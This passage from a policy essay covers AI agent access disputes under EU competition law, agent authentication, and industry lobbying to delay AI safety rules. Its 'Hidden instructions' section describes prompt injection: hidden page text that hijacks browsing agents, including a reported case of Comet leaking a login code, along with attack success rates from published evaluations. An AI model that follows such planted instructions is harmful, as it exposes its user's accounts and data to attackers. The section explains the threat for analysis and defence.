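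Neither account is complete. Apple's claim about unlimited access omits the part of Article 6(7) that lets an owner take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system if it can justify them. A news report quoted by Gruber (2026) on Daring Fireball, his blog about Apple, says that the company had not yet built the agent and wanted assurances from the EU before it started. In the same report, a Commission official complained of having no concrete proposal to assess. But a company has good reason not to spend months on software that a regulator may reject.

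EU customers can use Siri AI on Macs. Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, explains that the Mac's operating system is not on the DMA's list, so Apple doesn't have to share its functions there. Apple may be withholding Siri AI from EU iPhones because opening the iPhone would be dangerous, or because it doesn't want to share, and the difference between the two devices fits either explanation. In October Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones, and Rahmoune (2026), in *Siri AI sur iPhone*, suspected Apple of frustrating customers to pressure Brussels.

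### Hidden instructions

Amazon and Apple both argue that outside agents are unsafe, and the best evidence for this is an attack called prompt injection. A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions. An attacker can therefore write instructions on a page, for example in white text on a white background. An agent asked to summarise that page may follow the attacker's instructions instead, using any accounts the user is logged in to.

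In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser and AI assistant, showed that hidden text in a Reddit comment could make Perplexity's Comet browser fetch a user's email address and a one-time login code and post both where the attacker could read them. Perplexity released a fix. Brave had a commercial reason to look for the flaw, but the flaw was real. Amazon's pages could expose an agent to the same kind of attack because they contain many reviews and product descriptions written by strangers.

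Anthropic tested its own browser agent against these attacks that same month. In 123 test cases, 23.6 percent of attacks succeeded without special safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. By November 2025 it reported a success rate of about 1 percent against a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, when the attacker adapted its methods. The improvement is probably real, but Anthropic chose the tests itself and changed them between the two reports. A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with results published in 2026, is better evidence because outsiders wrote the attacks. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent to 8.5 percent.

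Whether 1 percent is low enough depends on how many attacks an agent encounters. If it reads 10,000 pages a year for its user and one page in a thousand contains an attack, it encounters ten attacks a year.

| Share of attacks that succeed | Chance that a user's agent is hijacked at least once in a year |
|---|---|
| 23.6% | 93% |
| 11.2% | 70% |
| 1% | 10% |

At the lowest rate, about 96,000 users in every million would still have their agent hijacked within the year. OpenAI has said that prompt injection, like scams, will probably never be fully solved. Platform owners are therefore right about the hazard. Agents need limits on what they can do as well as better models. If Comet had to ask the shopper before every purchase, a hijacked agent could not spend her money unnoticed, although it might still leak her address.

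### The owners' own agents

The hazard does not depend on who made the agent. Siri AI has to read emails and messages to be useful, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. Apple has one legitimate reason to treat outside agents more strictly, because it can inspect and repair its own assistant at any time but can't see inside a model on another company's servers. It could test whether that difference matters by publishing how often attacks on Siri AI succeed and asking rivals to match the figure. Its June announcement described the risks of AI systems in general but did not give the success rate of attacks on any of them, including its own.

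Amazon has been more consistent than Perplexity suggests. In 2025 it launched Buy for Me, an agent that orders products from other companies' websites when Amazon doesn't sell them. Early in 2026 several small shops complained that Amazon had listed their goods without asking, and Amazon replied that any business could opt out. So Amazon sends its agent into other shops until they object, while Perplexity kept sending Comet to Amazon after Amazon had objected. But a shop can object only once it notices the agent, and a small shop may have nobody watching, whereas Amazon had the staff to notice Comet.

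Meta refused to let rival assistants connect to WhatsApp, but its own agent, Muse, is useful only if banks and other companies let it connect to their services.

### Orders to open the system

A duty of equal treatment is the most direct remedy. Its main weakness is that it applies only to functions the owner gives its own service, so an owner can comply by giving them to nobody. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* confirms that the owner alone decides whether to launch a product. European iPhone users are therefore waiting for Siri AI, which the law does not forbid, and rival assistants have gained nothing from the delay except that Siri is also limited.

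Android is a better test because Google's assistant, Gemini, was already on it. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify what equal treatment means for Android, and on 16 July it adopted a binding decision covering 11 functions. These include voice activation, information about what the user is doing, actions across apps and the use of AI models stored on the phone, according to BTW Media. Google must make most of the changes by 1 August 2027. Google had argued that further rules would compromise privacy, security and innovation.

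The final decision partly met that objection. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), it lets Google require rivals to obtain a certificate for five sensitive functions, and Google administers the certificate. The April draft had not given Google this discretion. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, had praised that draft as well targeted because it covered the points of access an assistant needs to work properly. Requiring a certificate can be a sensible way to keep out agents that are easy to hijack, but Google has a conflict of interest in administering it because Google gains when a rival fails.

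The Android decision also complicates the dispute over Siri. A month after refusing Apple's plan, the Commission accepted a security check run by the platform owner, so it would probably have accepted some version of Apple's intermediary. Apple can answer that Gemini will keep its advantage on Android for another year, which is not so different from the 18 months Apple wanted. The Commission maintains that Google has had to comply since March 2024 and that the decision only clarifies how. This may be correct in law, but it makes little difference to rivals whose assistants still can't respond to a spoken command.

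Decisions of this type carry no fines by themselves. If Google ignores the measures, the Commission can open a separate case and fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20 percent for repeated breaches.

### Letting agents in on conditions

A website's owner can set conditions for an agent only if they can detect it. A user-agent string is poor identification because a program can put any text in it. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and others are developing a stronger method based on digital signatures. The agent's developer publishes one of a pair of keys and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published one. An impostor who copies the agent's name cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key.

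A shop could then decide what each agent may do. It might let a new agent search and fill a basket but leave payment to the customer, allow purchases up to $50 after some months without trouble, and withdraw that permission if the agent starts ordering things that people send back. Unlike Amazon's refusal, this would set a condition that developers could meet with evidence.

Perplexity's refusal to identify its agent makes sense because, under present rules, identification mainly helps Amazon block it. Signatures for agents would need to come with a duty on shops not to turn away an identified agent without a reason connected to its conduct. That duty would be no better without signatures, since shops would have to admit software they couldn't tell from a thief's.

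Someone would also have to pay for the testing. A flat yearly fee would burden small developers most, as the audit did in the X-ray example, so a regulator could ask owners to charge by usage instead. The regulator could also let one independent test count on every platform, so a start-up wouldn't have to pay Apple, Google and Amazon separately to check for the same weakness.

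## Lobbying to postpone AI safety rules

Amazon held back a product when it turned away Perplexity's shopping agent. AI developers and their large customers also try to delay safety rules, so that products reach the public before the rules apply. Lobbyists may find this easier than opposing a rule outright, because they can praise its aims and ask only for more time.

A rule's start date can matter as much as its text. Many rules exempt products already on sale when they take effect, so a later start date permanently exempts more products. Delay also gives opponents time to change the rule. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, due to take effect in February 2026. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, legislators later moved the date to June 2026, and a court fight followed.

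### How Europe moved its dates

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. The heaviest apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is stand-alone systems that help make decisions about people, for example in hiring, education, lending and policing. The second is safety parts of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Makers of both must manage risks, check data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible.

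Large American technology companies did most of the early lobbying against the EU's AI Act, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. In July 2025 the heads of 46 European companies and associations joined in with an open letter. The Sun Malaysia names Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral among them. They asked for a two-year pause in the rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The rules for general-purpose models were due to take effect the next month. Silicon Canals reports that the signatories called the pause a "clock-stop", to last until practical standards and guidance were in place.

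Poland and the Czech Republic also wanted a delay, but the European Commission kept to its timetable that summer, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In November it changed course and proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, the high-risk duties would start once the Commission had confirmed that standards were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC published a joint letter urging legislators to preserve the Act's scope and integrity.

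The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, accepted a delay but chose fixed dates instead of a link to standards, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The change took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

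| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| High-risk systems used in hiring, lending, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
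| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The companies got a 16-month delay for stand-alone systems, instead of the 24 months they wanted, and no delay for general-purpose models. Legislators also added a new ban to the Omnibus, so the law was a compromise.

For some products, the delay will last much longer than 16 months. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. A single unit sold before then exempts later units of the same model. Suppose a company starts selling software in October 2026 that screens 50,000 job applicants a month for private employers. Under the old timetable, it would have had to comply from the first day. Now the software can screen 700,000 applicants before the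 duties start in December 2027, and another 1.8 million over the following three years if its design does not change significantly.

European discrimination law still protects those applicants, but bias is hard to prove without the tests and records the Act would have required. The exemption also gives the company a reason not to redesign a flawed product, since a significant change would make all the Act's duties apply at once.

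### Were the standards really missing?

The industry's main argument for delay, that technical standards were not ready, was correct. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that they missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, after the rules' original start date, and the others were still in development.

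Standards matter because the law presumes that a system built to them complies. A company can comply without following them, but it has to decide for itself what counts as adequate accuracy or oversight, and a regulator may later disagree. This uncertainty is hardest on small firms, which can't afford much legal advice.

However, missing standards do not explain everything the companies wanted. The Commission has never requested standards for general-purpose models and relies on a code of practice instead. The executives complained in July 2025 that the code was not out yet, but it appeared within days of their letter, and the duties for these models started on time in August. Rules can therefore start without formal standards, at least when they cover a few companies with large legal teams. This is harder for the high-risk duties, which cover many more firms.

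The final law also fits the standards argument less well than the Commission's proposal did. Companies have until December 2027 even if the standards are ready early, and if the standards are late again, companies can use the same argument for a second delay. A fixed date does avoid one weakness of the Commission's version, under which company engineers, who help write the standards, could have prolonged the delay by working slowly. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives stalling a standards committee as an example of how industry can obstruct policy. The late European standards do not prove that this happened, since drafting standards for a new field is slow even when everyone cooperates.

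The exemption for products already on sale has nothing to do with standards. Legislators could have met the industry's objection by giving older systems a year to comply after the standards were published, without leaving some systems exempt indefinitely.

### The American fight over state laws

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so American states have written their own. Developers complain that they would have to follow many different sets of rules, and several want Congress to preempt the states, just as carmakers want it to for self-driving vehicles. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws, originally proposed to last ten years, from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again by November.

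In December 2025, President Trump bypassed Congress with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) calls the order a ban on state AI regulation, which overstates its legal effect, because a president can direct federal agencies but can't cancel a state law by order. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that no agency can do so either (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Courts may not fully agree, because Congress has given some agencies the power to override state rules in their own field. Even without a win in court, the order can delay state rules if legislators hold back bills for fear of a lawsuit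 or lost funding.

AI developers and their investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) writes that the super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, supports AI regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic.

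*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, tracked spending by AI super PACs. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's figures, puts the two rival networks' combined spending on the primaries at $50.7 million. Of that, $21.3 million was spent on one New York candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill as a state legislator. Leading the Future opposed him, Public First supported him, and he lost in June. Only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

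Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in the general election, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Republicans lost widely that year, so Public First went too far in calling the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. The industry's own claims of success are no more reliable. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million and won all the safe races they entered, but most of their money in competitive races supported losing candidates.

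Neither count measures how the spending may affect politicians it doesn't target. A state legislator who saw $21.3 million spent on one colleague's race may decide not to write an AI bill, and election results would not show this. Bores, on the other hand, told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that their bills must survive a presidential veto and sees this as a chance for light regulation. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but considers a federal standard possible. One starting point for a federal standard is a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.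 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

If a federal law ended state AI laws on the day the president signed it, but its own duties started two years later, companies would face neither set of rules for those two years. Congress could avoid that gap by leaving each state law in force until the federal duty replacing it began.

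### Developers who ask for rules

Some developers have asked governments to regulate them. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate committee that a federal agency license the most capable models. Investors and makers of open models objected that licences would protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, a benefit Stigler called control over entry.

Those who allege regulatory capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies' accusations of capture are sincere, citing Andreessen Horowitz among other examples. The firm invests in AI start-ups, which would save money without rules, whatever the effect on safety.

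The details of a rule are better evidence of its effects than either side's motives. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using a very large amount of computing power. A start-up below those limits pays little or nothing, so the law can't burden it as the flat audit fee burdened the small X-ray company. Anthropic may still gain, because it already published a safety policy and the law makes its large competitors do the same, but the public gets the information either way.

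Requiring every developer to get a licence before releasing a model would favour the largest companies, unless the fee and paperwork increased with the developer's size.

### What research can show about influence

Researchers have studied capture in AI policy in three main ways, and each leaves the effect of lobbying on the final rules uncertain.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models. After general questions about the industry's goals, they showed the experts a table of ways companies can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

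| Means of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, by steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and hearings | 13 |
| Influencing academics, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| Media influence | 7 |
| The high status of people in the industry | 7 |

Most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. The majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, while public debate had focused on strict rules that keep out rivals. The interviews are useful because much lobbying leaves no public record, but they reflect the opinions of well-placed observers, and the table may have prompted some answers.

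Calling an outcome regulatory capture requires some agreement on what the public interest is, but the experts interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Someone who puts innovation first and someone who puts preventing harm first could disagree about whether the European delay was capture.

Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, including lobbying, political donations and hyping the technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They had collected 25 of the articles because they were about capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles from periods around three international AI summits. The researchers found 249 instances, with at least one mechanism in 89 of the articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15.

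Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the researchers collected themselves but only 3 percent of the Reuters sample, so the measured frequency of a tactic depends heavily on which articles are included. The categories also leave room for judgement. Two people read each article separately, and their lists of mechanisms matched exactly for 21 articles and had nothing in common for 35. They then resolved their differences by discussion and dropped any label they could not agree on.

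The list also counts a government repeating an industry's arguments as a mechanism of capture. A minister who agrees with companies because they are right would look the same as one who has given in to them. For example, the claim that Europe's standards were late came from industry, but it was true. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

American agencies must consider written public comments before they make a rule, and these comments are a more direct record of what companies tell regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, after excluding others mainly because they were shorter than two pages. It used language models to find the evidence each comment cited. Businesses cited less than most other organisations. In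 comments of the same length, governments, universities, advocacy groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

This result counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence in public comments. Companies can also use private meetings, lobbying and the press, so the result doesn't show that they have little influence. Trade associations, which often speak for the same firms, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Citations also don't measure whether a comment worked, and Tran and colleagues could not test this because many of the proposals never became rules. They mention Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the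 binding text.

Measuring the influence of lobbying requires knowing what a government would have done without it, which is hard to establish for the European delay. In July 2025 the Commission refused to postpone the AI Act, but in November it proposed a postponement. In between, companies kept lobbying, but the standards bodies also missed their second deadline, in August. Either could have changed the Commission's position. Internal Commission papers from those months might show how much each mattered, but more newspaper articles or interviews with outsiders probably would not.

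### The case for waiting

Opponents of early rules argue that haste can lead to regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI may expose it to the slower danger of rules that serve the industry. It draws on a 2025 article by Thomas Metcalf, who gives three reasons why AI is prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. The R Street Institute has a similar worry about large developers who welcome regulation.

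This is a good argument against a licence that OpenAI helps to design. It is a weaker argument for postponing rules in general, because waiting does not make companies share what they know or spread their resources more widely. If the leading developers keep growing, they may have more influence over a rule written in 2029 than over one written today.

Delaying a badly aimed rule also does not improve it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, yet she criticizes the Omnibus because its changes are "more cosmetic than real" and, in her view, only postpone the problem. Some of the changes do have substance, such as letting small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system that the Act had reserved for the very smallest companies. That reduces the fixed cost of complying, which helps an entrant for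 longer than 16 extra months would.

Legislators could also give each duty its own start date, according to how much about it is still uncertain. A company needs a standard to know how accurate a hiring system must be, but it can keep records of the system's decisions and report serious failures without one. Those duties would make regulators less dependent on companies for information, and that dependence is one of Metcalf's three causes of capture. If the EU had started record-keeping in August 2026 and postponed only the duties that needed standards, its regulators would have had 16 months of records from hiring and lending systems by December 2027.
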